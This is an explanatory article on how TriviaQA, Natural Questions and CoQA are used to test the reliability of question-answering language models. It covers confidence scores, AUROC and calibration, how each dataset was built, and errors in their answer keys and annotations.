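# TriviaQA, Natural Questions and CoQA as tests of the reliability of question-answering models

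## How a question-answering dataset is used to test reliability

TriviaQA, Natural Questions and CoQA are three large collections of questions with known answers. Research groups published them between 2017 and 2019 to train and compare programs that read a text and answer questions about it. Today researchers mostly use the questions to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They want to know how often the models answer correctly and whether anything in the models' behaviour indicates which answers are wrong.

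Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, while reliability here means whether a user can tell when the model is right. Two models that each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly have the same accuracy but can differ in reliability. If one has low confidence in most of its 40 errors, its user can check the low-confidence answers and rely on the rest. If the other is equally confident in every answer, its user must check all 100 or accept the errors.

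Many studies need to measure only accuracy. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, for example, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) neutralised parts of two models that contribute to story-writing and found that accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions rose. A study of reliability also needs a second number for each answer.

### From a question to a label and a confidence

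One question in TriviaQA is which rock group Dave Gilmore (the dataset's spelling) and Roger Waters played in. The dataset lists "Pink Floyd" as the reference answer, meaning an answer that counts as correct. The model generates its own answer, and a rule or a second language model compares it with the reference and labels it right or wrong. This is the correctness label. A confidence measure then gives the model's answer a number, which is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The evaluator repeats this for several thousand questions and combines the labels and confidence values into a single summary score.

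The summary score uses each answer's label but not its text. If the rule marks "the Floyd" wrong when it is correct, high confidence in that answer counts against the confidence measure.

The traditional labelling rules compare words. TriviaQA and CoQA took theirs from Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, an earlier dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals a reference answer once case, punctuation and articles are gone. Write $a$ for the model's answer, $R$ for the set of reference answers and $N$ for this clean-up:

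$$\mathrm{EM}(a,R)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } N(a)=N(r) \text{ for some } r \in R\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Token F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference answer, and the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the answer. With $o(a,r)$ for the number of shared words and $|a|$ and $|r|$ for the two lengths, this simplifies to

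$$\mathrm{F1}(a,R)=\max_{r\in R}\ \frac{2\,o(a,r)}{|a|+|r|}.$$

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) reports a mismatch between "Napoleonic" and "Napoleonic Wars" among the errors of an early reading system. Exact match gives this pair a score of 0, while token F1 gives it 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67.

Anyone who uses a graded score in a reliability test has to choose a cutoff above which an answer counts as correct. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, accepted answers that scored above 0.3 on ROUGE-L, another word-overlap score. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, had GPT-3.5 grade each answer between 0 and 1 and accepted those above 0.7.

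The confidence number can be the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer, a percentage that the model gives when asked, or a measure of how much several sampled answers to the same question agree. Lin and colleagues mostly compare sampled answers. By one of their measures, ten answers to the Pink Floyd question contained slightly more than two distinct meanings, while ten answers to a question about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier (cancer) contained almost six. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, also groups sampled answers by meaning.

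A count of meanings is calculated once per question, so every answer to that question receives the same number. Lin and colleagues call such a number uncertainty and use confidence for a number that applies to one particular answer. They found that confidence better predicted whether a given answer was right. Many papers ignore the distinction and use an uncertainty measure with its sign reversed as the confidence measure.

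### From confidences to a score

For example, suppose a model answers five questions. Its three right answers have confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and its two wrong answers have confidence 0.6 and 0.2. Its accuracy is 60%.

In selective prediction the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$ and declines otherwise. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of answer $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. For $n$ questions,

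$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i>t],\qquad \text{accuracy}(t)=\frac{\sum_i y_i\,\mathbf{1}[c_i>t]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i>t]}.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the system answers three of the five questions and gets two right, so coverage is 60% and accuracy is 67%. With a threshold of 0.7, it answers two and gets both right, so coverage falls to 40% and accuracy rises to 100%. The gain can also be large in practice. When Lin and colleagues tested LLaMA, an open model from Meta, on TriviaQA, keeping only the half of the questions with the most confident answers raised accuracy from 62% to about 90% without changing the model.

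How often a system may decline to answer depends on the application, so researchers prefer a score that covers all thresholds. They usually choose AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers the system accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts at each threshold. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that about 60% of them used AUROC.

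The area has a plainer meaning: it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_+$ right and $n_-$ wrong answers, and ties counting half,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Big).$$

The five answers form 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The answers at 0.9 and 0.8 beat both wrong answers, which makes four pairs in the right order. The right answer at 0.4 beats the wrong one at 0.2 but loses to the one at 0.6. Five pairs of six are in order, and AUROC is 0.83. A measure that assigns confidence at random scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. (Readers who go to Kuhn and colleagues for the definition will find it the wrong way round, with the correct answer having the higher *uncertainty*. Their results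 follow the normal direction.)

AUROC looks only at order. Calibration is about the numbers themselves: of the answers with confidence near 0.8, about 80% should be right. The common summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}(b)-\text{mean confidence}(b)\,\big|.$$

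Suppose one bin holds answers with confidence up to 0.5 and another holds the rest. The lower bin contains the answers at 0.4 and 0.2, with mean confidence 0.3 and accuracy 0.5. The upper bin has mean confidence 0.77 and accuracy 0.67. The error weights each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the answers, so it is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14.

The same confidences can do well on one score and badly on the other. Halving all five confidences keeps their order, so AUROC stays at 0.83, but the calibration error more than doubles, to 0.31. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 reduces the calibration error to zero, but AUROC falls to 0.5 and the confidences no longer help in deciding which answers to check.

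Kuhn and colleagues argue that AUROC suits free text better than calibration scores such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between $c_i$ and $y_i$. A language model assigns a probability to one string of words, but an answer is correct because of its meaning, which can be worded in countless ways. Proper calibration would require adding up the probabilities of all those wordings. This argument is sound for confidence that comes from word probabilities, but much weaker for a model that outputs a figure such as "80%", which anyone can compare with the results. Scores that aren't on a probability scale can also be calibrated. Lin and colleagues' raw scores can be 0.4 or 10, and a simple adjustment turned them into usable probabilities.

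Lin and colleagues note that AUROC needs yes-or-no labels and is hard to interpret. A user cannot tell from an AUROC of 0.83 how many errors remain among the accepted answers, because that also depends on how many errors the model made to begin with. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is accuracy averaged over every possible rate of declining. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, declining at random gives 61.2, a perfect ordering gives 87.0, and their best measure reached 85.3. For OPT, an older and weaker model, a perfect ordering gives only 54.7, so these areas are hard to compare across models unless the random and perfect scores are reported with them.

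Reporting several scores together avoids some of these problems. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models trained on anonymised text, which suppresses their recall of facts. On questions with a supporting text, the models trained on anonymised text had a lower calibration error (0.091 against 0.128) and a higher AUROC (0.781 against 0.742), neither of which implies the other.

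### Closed-book and open-book tests

In a closed-book test, the model receives only the question and must answer from what it learned in training. In an open-book test, it also receives a text that contains, or may contain, the answer. The term "closed-book question answering" and the practice of testing language models this way on such datasets go back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compared the test to an exam for which a student has to memorise the material beforehand. Radford and colleagues had tried something similar with GPT-2 in 2019. TriviaQA and Natural Questions both come with documents, but Roberts and colleagues left these out and trained Google's T5 models to answer from the question alone. On TriviaQA's development questions, exact match rose from 23.8% for the version with 220 million parameters (the adjustable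 numbers in a model) to 42.3% for the one with 11 billion.

In a closed-book test, a model answers mostly from what it memorised in training. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, training on anonymised text cut the closed-book accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on SQuAD's questions from 33.4% to 1.8%.

Open-book tests vary in how much the supplied text helps. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small language models with and without a passage containing the answer. Every model did much better with the passage, but the relative gain was smaller for larger models. On SQuAD's questions, the dataset's own paragraph helped more than a passage from the models' training data. *NanoKnow* likens the dataset's paragraph to an answer booklet and the training passage to a textbook.

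CoQA tests whether a model can answer a series of questions about a passage it is given. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual prompt, which contains the passage, then the earlier questions in the conversation with their reference answers, then the new question. Because the prompt includes reference answers instead of the model's own, a mistake on one question does not carry over to later ones.

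Wrong answers in the closed-book setting usually occur because the model lacks the fact or fails to recall it, but when the passage is provided, they more likely come from misreading. A confidence measure that detects missing knowledge may not detect misreading, which is a good reason to test it in both settings.

### Why these three datasets

Question-answering datasets are used mainly because their answers are easy to check. Kuhn and colleagues chose question answering because judging correctness takes less human work than it does for summaries, and Lin and colleagues give much the same reason. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation*, add that off-the-shelf models do well on CoQA and TriviaQA and that results on these datasets correlate strongly with human evaluations. That correlation can hold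 only where the labelling rule agrees with human judgement.

The lack of answer options also helps. On a four-option test, random guessing gets 25% of answers right, and these lucky answers obscure the link between confidence and correctness. CoQA only partly avoids this problem, because 19.8% of its answers are "yes" or "no" (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018). Guessing at random on those questions would get about a tenth of the dataset right.

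Researchers also choose these datasets partly out of habit. Lin and colleagues reused CoQA and TriviaQA from Kuhn and colleagues and added Natural Questions as a harder case. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2024), in *CSS*, then used all three, with the same question counts. Reusing datasets makes papers easy to compare, but it is not evidence that the questions resemble what people ask chatbots.

| Dataset | Source of questions | Text supplied | Usual evaluation size | Form of answer |
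|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia and quiz websites | None | 9,960 | Mostly names and titles, with aliases (other accepted names) |
| NQ-Open | Google searches | None | 3,610 | At most five tokens (words or parts of words) |
| CoQA | Paid workers conversing about a passage | Passage and earlier turns | 7,983 | Free text, 2.7 words on average |

In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) made NQ-Open from Natural Questions by keeping only the questions with short answers and removing the Wikipedia page paired with each one. Its 3,610 test questions come from the original development set, because the official test set is private. The 7,983 CoQA test questions are also that dataset's development set, although Chen and colleagues call them the test set.

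TriviaQA's size causes more confusion, and two TriviaQA scores may be based on different questions. The validation file in Hugging Face's *trivia_qa*, a widely used online copy, has 17,944 rows, exactly the sum of the two development sets that Joshi and colleagues released. One has 7,993 questions with Wikipedia pages and the other has 9,951 with web pages, but most of the questions occur in both. Lin and colleagues removed the duplicates, which left 9,960 questions. Other papers use the 11,313 test questions of Lee and colleagues, who started from an unfiltered release, and Kuhn and colleagues took 8,000 questions from the training set.

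All of these sets are large enough to keep sampling error small. For a model that gets half its answers right, the 95% margin on accuracy is about 1 percentage point with 9,960 questions and 1.6 points with 3,610. The margin is about 10 points with 100 questions, the number that Ilia and Aziz drew from TriviaQA to label by hand. CoQA's margin is wider than its size suggests because its development questions come from only 500 passages, with about 16 questions per passage, and a model that misinterprets a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong.

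## TriviaQA: quiz questions with lists of accepted answers

Quiz enthusiasts wrote the questions in TriviaQA for other people to answer, and many still read that way. In a sample on the University of Washington's website, a question about "cete", the collective noun for badgers, ends with a note for the quizmaster on how to pronounce the word. Questions average 14 words and often give more clues than necessary.

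Joshi and colleagues collected the questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then looked for supporting documents. For SQuAD, by contrast, paid workers wrote questions about paragraphs in front of them, and writers who can see a paragraph tend to reuse its words. When Joshi and colleagues compared 100 TriviaQA questions with the Wikipedia sentences that answered them, 69% of the questions had a different sentence structure and 41% used different words for the same things. Because the TriviaQA questions were written separately from the documents, they make sense on their own and are also suitable for closed-book tests.

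### Construction and sizes

Joshi and colleagues first dropped questions of fewer than four words, which were mostly too simple or too vague. They then entered each question into the Bing search engine without its answer, to avoid biasing the results. From the top 50 results they removed the quiz sites and any page with "trivia", "question" or "answer" in its address, then downloaded the first ten that remained. For a second set of documents, they used TAGME, a program that links phrases in a text to Wikipedia articles, and fetched the articles on the people, places and things mentioned in each question.

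Finally, they discarded every document that did not contain the answer string. This left 95,956 question-answer pairs with 40,478 different answers, and 662,659 documents averaging 2,895 words. An unfiltered release keeps all 110,495 pairs. On the dataset's home page, Joshi and colleagues recommend this version for systems that must search for their own evidence, since some of its documents do not contain the answer.

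| Part of TriviaQA | Training questions | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Wikipedia articles | 61,888 | 7,993 | 7,701 |
| With web pages | 76,496 | 9,951 | 9,509 |
| Wikipedia, verified by a human reader | none | 297 | 584 |
| Web, verified by a human reader | none | 322 | 733 |
| Unfiltered | 87,622 | 11,313 | 10,832 |

The figures in the unfiltered row come from the dataset card of Joshi and colleagues and add up to 109,767, slightly below the published total. Teams submitted their test-set predictions to an online leaderboard, which is one reason later studies mostly use the development questions.

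The filter affects closed-book results even though a closed-book model is never given the documents. For the roughly 14,500 pairs that appear only in the unfiltered release, the search found no document containing the answer string. Some of those answers are probably obscure, and others are probably worded unusually. A model is likely to score lower on such questions, so the test is probably harder in studies that use the 11,313 unfiltered development questions than in those that use the 9,960 filtered ones.

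### Distant supervision

To train a reading system, researchers need texts with the answers marked. Marking 662,659 documents by hand was impractical, so Joshi and colleagues used distant supervision, assuming that a document containing the answer string also answers the question. When they trained BiDAF, a neural network that had done well on SQuAD, they treated the first occurrence of the string as the correct passage.

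An example from the TriviaQA paper shows how this filter can fail. The question is which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean Sea during the Second World War. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. A document might describe it as a 1961 British-American war film and name its director, but never mention the Dodecanese Campaign. The document would pass the filter because it contains the answer string. However, a reader who did not already know the answer could not find it there, and a system trained on the document would learn to pick out a film title without evidence that it answers the question.

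To find out how often this happens, Joshi and colleagues asked a human annotator to answer 986 questions from the Wikipedia articles and 1,345 from the web pages. The annotator was to abstain unless the document contained the minimum facts needed to answer. For example, a document that names Brigham Young only as the founder of Salt Lake City is enough to answer the question of who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City.

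The annotator's answers matched the reference answers for 79.6% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.3% of the web questions (79.7% and 75.4% elsewhere in the same paper). Joshi and colleagues use these figures to measure both document quality and human performance on the task. Most of the shortfall is probably due to documents that lack the necessary facts, so "80% human performance" doesn't measure how much people know about trivia, and a model that answers from memory could score higher.

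The questions that the annotator answered correctly became the verified subsets, which contain 881 Wikipedia questions and 1,055 web questions, somewhat more than the percentages above imply. On the development questions, BiDAF's exact-match score rose from 40.3% on the full set to 47.5% on the verified subset with Wikipedia articles, and from 41.1% to 51.4% with web pages. Better documents account for part of this gain, but verification also removed questions that had bad reference answers or that the annotator found too difficult.

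Missing evidence does no harm in a closed-book test, but a wrong reference answer does. One record in a copy on Hugging Face asks which Christian festival falls 40 days after the resurrection of Christ. The correct answer is Ascension Day, but the reference answer is Pentecost, and the accepted names for it include "The fiftieth day". A model is therefore marked wrong for answering correctly and right for repeating the quiz-setter's mistake.

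The verified subsets offer some protection against mistaken reference answers, because a human reader reached each answer from a document. But they contain at most 619 development questions, and a document can repeat the same mistake.

### Where the accepted answers come from

The websites usually supplied one answer per question. Joshi and colleagues used Wikipedia to extend most of these answers into lists. By their count, 92.85% of the answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, 4.17% are numerical expressions and 2.98% are free text. The titles include ordinary words such as "barber" and "soup" as well as names. About a third of the titles refer to people and about a quarter refer to places.

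When an answer is the title of a Wikipedia article, TriviaQA also accepts all the alternative titles that lead to that article, including nicknames, foreign names and common misspellings. The record for "aardvark" has 15 entries, among them "Ardvark", "Cape Ant-eater" and the scientific name *Orycteropus afer*. Lists for countries are often much longer. Without these aliases, exact match would reject "Republic of Poland" when the expected answer is "Poland". Natural Questions and CoQA accept far fewer answers per question.

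Joshi and colleagues describe using only the single given answer for numbers and free text. The released records do list alternative forms of numbers, such as "1066" and "one thousand and sixty-six" for the Battle of Stamford Bridge, but not of free-text answers. For example, one question asks for a country that hosted the Winter Olympics, and its only accepted answer is "CANADA (1988)", so exact match rejects "Canada".

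The link from a quiz answer to a Wikipedia article can also go wrong. Many answers have several meanings, and the list then covers the wrong meaning. For Huey Lewis's backing band, the News, the accepted answers include "Current events" and "Odd news". For the musical *Hair*, they include "Human hairlessness". For Estimate, the Queen's horse that won the 2013 Ascot Gold Cup, a model could also get credit for "Overestimate".

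These absurd additions rarely change a label, since a competent model would not give them as answers. A few, however, can cause a wrong answer to be marked correct. In the first records of the Hugging Face copy of the dataset, the accepted names for Sinclair Lewis, who won the 1930 Nobel Prize in Literature, include "Grace Hegger". A document in the same record states that she was his first wife. The aardvark question asks which animal's name means "earth pig" in Dutch, and "Earth pig" is an accepted answer, so a model can be marked correct for repeating a phrase from the question.

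Missing names do more damage, because they turn correct answers into errors, even answers more complete than the quiz-setter's. One question asks in which decade *Billboard* magazine first published an American hit chart. The quiz answer, "30s", was linked to the article on the years 30 to 39 AD, so the list accepts "30s AD" but not "1930s". Another question asks which William wrote *Lord of the Flies*. The quiz answer, "Golding", was linked to a page about the surname, and the list does not include "William Golding". Exact match therefore rejects the author's full name, although token F1 gives it 0.67.

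A list of names also cannot express a condition in the question. One question asks for the year House of Commons proceedings were first televised, "to within a year either side". The quiz-setter would have accepted 1988, 1989 or 1990, but the record lists only 1989.

In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber took aliases from knowledge bases, which are structured collections of facts about people, places and things. They added these aliases to the reference answers of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, and exact-match scores rose on all three. A longer list of answers can never lower an exact-match score, so the rise indicates missing aliases only to the extent that the new names are correct, and the Grace Hegger case is a reason to check them.

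### A reading of 100 rejected answers

Joshi and colleagues also read 100 BiDAF predictions that exact match had marked wrong, drawn at random from the development questions with Wikipedia articles. For 19, none of the documents contained the evidence for the answer. In 3 cases the reference answer was wrong, in another 3 the prediction was a valid answer missing from the list, and 12 predictions were partly correct, like "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". Most of the rest were reading comprehension errors, such as choosing a similar name from the same article.

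Six of the 100 errors involved a fault in the answer key, or 18 if the partly correct predictions count as well. BiDAF got about 60% of the questions wrong, so six in every 100 errors is about 3.6% of all questions. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only 100 errors, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to over 7%.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about applying this result to current models. BiDAF copied its answers from the document, while a language model generates its own wording and may more often produce a valid answer that isn't on the list. The sample also contained only rejected predictions, so it excluded any wrong answers that exact match had accepted.

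Even so, a small rate of faulty keys matters more as models improve. For BiDAF, six errors in 100 hardly affected the overall results. But suppose a model gets 4% of the questions wrong, and faulty keys mark another 3% of its answers wrong when they are right. Its measured error rate is 7%, and three in seven of its apparent errors are correct answers. If a researcher used these labels to test whether low confidence predicts error, many of the errors would be answers for which high confidence was appropriate.

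### The 2026 curated subset

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUAS_n*, made the most recent attempt to clean up part of the dataset. They propose a family of scores that penalize both wrong answers and poor confidence values. They wanted to test these scores on TriviaQA, but found in preliminary experiments that automatic correctness labels were often wrong, so they reviewed a random sample of questions by hand.

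Estienne and colleagues removed problematic questions before labelling any answers. Some had garbled wording, such as "Who first drew Mickey Mouse when ?Disney first supplied the voice?" Others had answers that had changed since the quiz, including one about the last British man to reach a Grand Slam singles final. A third group had nonsense or offensive messages among the reference answers, which they reported on the dataset's Hugging Face page. The offensive entries may well have come from Wikipedia's alternative titles. The subset still contains a milder example, "Masshole Commonwealth", as an accepted name for Massachusetts.

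Estienne and colleagues report that 455 questions remained after removals from an original sample of 450, so at least one figure is wrong. The 455 is probably correct, because it equals the sum of the two groups they describe next. The size of the original sample is therefore uncertain, and readers can't calculate from the paper what share of TriviaQA's questions failed the review.

Estienne and colleagues tested seven language models, from the small Qwen3.5 4B to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without giving them any documents. Each model answered every question under two prompts, one for an answer alone and one for an answer with a probability. For 256 questions, every answer matched a reference answer, and the reviewers accepted the answers without further checks. They read the answers to the other 199 questions and labelled them by hand.

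Skipping the 256 questions saved work at little risk, but some errors may remain. Estienne and colleagues say they removed differences of form, then searched for the reference answer anywhere in the model's answer. This method would accept "18" when the reference answer is "8". It also cannot detect a mistake that the quiz-setter and all seven models share.

The published subset on Hugging Face keeps the questions and lists of accepted answers but leaves the document fields empty. Reviewers appear to have added answers to some lists, such as "rio de la plata" for the River Plate. Other lists still contain errors. The accepted names for Abraham's wife include Jack Carter and Jo Lupo, characters in the television series *Eureka*, and the accepted answers for the country whose capital is Nouakchott are those for the ancient kingdom of Mauretania. Some dated or misspelt questions also remain,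 such as "What city will host the 2016 Olympics?" These problems will still affect researchers who use exact match to label a new model's answers on the subset.

The hand-made labels also cannot be reused for new models, because each label applies to a particular answer. Estienne and colleagues could not use the labels from an earlier project, which had labelled five language models' answers on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by hand. They had to run the models again to obtain confidence values, and the new answers would probably have differed.

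The subset is also small for testing confidence in strong models. With the answer-only prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 20 of the 455 questions (4.4%) wrong according to the human labels. Relabelling two or three of those could noticeably change the model's AUROC.

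## Natural Questions: search queries on which annotators disagree

The questions in Natural Questions were typed into Google by people who wanted to know the answers. An annotator later looked for an answer to each one on a Wikipedia page. Unlike a quiz-setter, who has an answer in mind from the start, the annotators had to work out what a stranger wanted to know. They often disagreed with one another, and *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) measured how much.

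### From a search log to an annotated page

Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who built the dataset at Google, started with anonymised queries of eight words or more that several users had entered within a short period. They chose longer queries because these are harder for a program to understand. Many long queries are not questions, so they kept only those that matched one of five grammatical patterns. One pattern is "who", "when" or "where" followed directly by a form of "do" or a modal verb, as in "where does the nature conservancy get its funding". Another matches queries without a question word, such as "american comedian on have i got news for you". In a manual check, the patterns matched most questions except those beginning with "how to", which are therefore rare in the dataset.

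Kwiatkowski and colleagues then ran each question through Google's search engine. They discarded the question if no Wikipedia page appeared in the top five results, and otherwise paired it with the highest-ranked Wikipedia page. The questions still look like search queries, mostly in lower case and often with loose grammar, as in "who sings now you re just somebody i used to know".

Lee and colleagues write that quiz questions contain hints that a person looking for information would not give. They add that search queries avoid this problem, but annotators need a tool to find the answers, which moderately biases the answers towards whatever the tool returns. In Natural Questions, the tool selected the page, which also determined which meaning of the question the annotators answered.

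A pool of about 50 annotators went through the pairs, spending 80 seconds on each on average. Each annotator made three decisions in a row:

1. **Is it a good question?** The annotator decided this before seeing the page. A bad question is ambiguous, incomprehensible, based on a clearly false assumption, a request for an opinion, or not clearly a request for facts.
2. **Is there a long answer?** For a good question, the annotator selected the earliest paragraph, table, list or part of a list or table that contained enough information to infer the answer. If no single element was enough, the annotator marked "no answer", even if the information was scattered across the page.
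3. **Is there a short answer?** Within the long answer, the annotator marked one or more names or phrases that answered the question, chose "yes" or "no", or recorded that no short answer was possible.

For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the long answer is a paragraph about the actor's appearance and the short answer is "jet-black". The question "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode" has the short answer "no". For "why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r", a paragraph explains the custom, but the annotator found no short answer.

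| Outcome of the three decisions | Share of training questions |
|---|---|
| Bad question | 14% |
| Good question, but no answer on the page | 37% |
| Long answer only | 13% |
| Long answer and short answer | 35% |
| Long answer and "yes" or "no" | 1% |

Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the questions and a short or yes/no answer for 36%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the 51% without a long answer in the dataset because they consider deciding whether to answer a core part of the task.

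The public release has 307,373 training questions with one annotator each and 7,830 development questions with five annotators each. The private test set has another 7,842 questions, also with five annotators each.

### What the experts thought of the answers

Four of the dataset's creators, who had prepared the annotators' guidelines, served as experts and checked a random sample of 139 annotations that contained a long answer. Each judged every answer independently, and the four then met to agree on a verdict. They repeated the procedure for short answers.

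An answer was "correct" if it was right beyond a reasonable doubt. It was "correct (but debatable)" if a reasonable person could be satisfied with it but could also reasonably doubt it. It was "wrong" if there was no convincing evidence that it was correct.

| Experts' verdict | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

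One debatable case is "who was the first person to see earth from space". The annotator selected a passage saying that Yuri Gagarin was the first human to travel into space. The experts thought Gagarin was probably the right answer but noted that his spacecraft might not have had a window. The annotator's answer to "what did dorothy ask the wizard of oz" was wrong. The marked phrase says that Dorothy must go to the Emerald City and ask the Wizard to help her, which does not answer the question.

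Kwiatkowski and colleagues report a precision of 84% for the short answers annotators gave, counting as acceptable both the 51% that were clearly correct and the 33% that were debatable. They argue that a debatable answer would still be very useful to someone who had typed the question into a search engine, but they also say that an annotator would be justified in either giving or withholding it.

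The higher figure makes sense for judging a search engine, but the debatable answers are a problem in a test of confidence. A model with accurate information might reasonably give Gagarin as its answer with low confidence. The correctness label cannot reflect that doubt, so the evaluation counts the low confidence against the confidence measure.

The 16% estimate is imprecise: if the samples of short and long answers were about the same size, the true share of wrong answers could plausibly be between 10% and 22%. The experts also judged answers by the evidence in the passage, so an answer they called wrong could still be true. The share of reference answers that are false may therefore be lower than the share they called wrong, which matters in a closed-book test, where models answer without the passage.

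Precision also doesn't account for answers that the annotators missed. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) examined 450 development questions for which all the annotators had agreed that the page contained no answer, and found that 8% did have an answer on the page. For example, the annotators found no answer to "who played will smith's girlfriend in independence day" on the film's Wikipedia page, although the page named Vivica A. Fox.

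### Twenty-five annotators on the same question

The experts judged one annotator's answer at a time. To measure how much annotators differ, Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected 24 more annotations for each question in the sample. They report 302 questions with 25 annotations each.

The short answers varied most for "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". Six annotators marked "to the lungs", four marked "the lungs" and four marked "lungs". Another six marked more precise answers, such as a long phrase tracing the blood through the pulmonary valve and into the artery leading to each lung. The remaining five decided the page had no adequate short answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues count 11 distinct correct answers, although their breakdown allows for at most nine.

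The 20 annotators who answered agreed on the physiology, but their different wordings affect exact match. The rule removes articles, so it treats "lungs" and "the lungs" as the same answer, but it keeps "to", so "to the lungs" is different. A development question has only five annotators, so the accepted wordings depend on who they are. If five of these 25 people had been chosen at random to annotate the question, there is a 12% chance that none of them would have marked "lungs" or "the lungs", and exact match would then reject a model's answer of "lungs". The chance for "to the lungs" is 22%.

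Answers to most questions vary less than this. On average, the most popular short answer to a question accounts for 64% of the short answers annotators gave, and the three most popular account for 90%. Long answers vary even less, with 83% of annotations agreeing on the most popular one.

Annotators also disagreed about whether a question had an answer. For "who lives in the imperial palace in tokyo", 22 of the 25 gave a short answer, but only three chose "The Imperial Family", which the experts judged correct. Only five gave a short answer for "when are hops added to the brewing process", and only three for "what does the word china mean in chinese".

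Asai and Choi found that any two of a question's five annotators agree 78.9% of the time on whether the page answers it. Annotators find an answer for about half of the questions, so two people deciding at random would agree about 50% of the time.

Long answers were more often wrong when few annotators found one for the question. Of the 139 long answers in the expert study, 122 belonged to questions for which at least 40% of the 25 annotators had found a long answer. The experts judged 114 of these 122 correct or debatable. They judged about 35% of the other 17 wrong. (The paper prints "11/17" beside this percentage, but 11 must be the number that were not wrong, since 6 of 17 is 35%.)

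### The two-of-five rule

Kwiatkowski and colleagues used these results to design the official scoring rule. If at least two of the five annotators gave an answer, the system must give an answer that matches at least one of theirs. If fewer than two gave an answer, the system must decline to answer.

Write $a$ for the system's answer, $r_1,\dots,r_5$ for the annotators' responses, $\varnothing$ for "no answer" and $g$ for the number of annotators who gave an answer. The score for one question is

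$$h=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g\ge 2,\ a\neq\varnothing \text{ and } a=r_j \text{ for some } j\\ 1 & \text{if } g<2 \text{ and } a=\varnothing\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose three of the five annotators of the right-ventricle question answered "to the lungs", "lungs" and "lungs", and the other two gave no answer. Because three annotators answered, the system has to answer. It scores 1 for "lungs" or "to the lungs", even though only one annotator chose the second wording, and 0 for "the pulmonary artery" or for declining to answer.

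Now suppose that one annotator answered "lungs" and the other four gave no answer. The system then scores 1 only if it declines to answer. "Lungs" scores 0, even though the question, the page and the facts about the heart are the same in both cases.

The chance of each outcome depends on how many annotators tend to answer the question. If a share $p$ of all annotators would give an answer, the probability that fewer than two out of five do so is

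$$P(g<2)=(1-p)^5+5p(1-p)^4.$$

For the hops question, $p$ is about 5/25, or 0.2, which gives a 74% probability that the official rule would treat the question as having no short answer. With a different set of five annotators, the rule could require an answer to the same question.

### How well people score

Researchers report results on the original dataset as precision, recall and F1. Here precision is the share of the system's answers that the rule accepts. Recall covers only the questions that at least two annotators answered, and is the share of these for which the system gives an accepted answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the whole dataset, unlike token F1, which is calculated for a single answer.

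To estimate human performance, Kwiatkowski and colleagues took five of the 25 annotations of each question as the reference and scored another annotator against them. For short answers, a single annotator had a precision of 63.4%, a recall of 52.6% and an F1 of 57.5.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also combined the answers of 20 annotators into one "super-annotator". It gives no answer when too few of the 20 gave one (fewer than eight, in the long-answer results) and otherwise gives their most common answer. On short answers, it had a precision of 79.1%, a recall of 72.6% and an F1 of 75.7. The researchers treat these scores as an effective upper limit for models.

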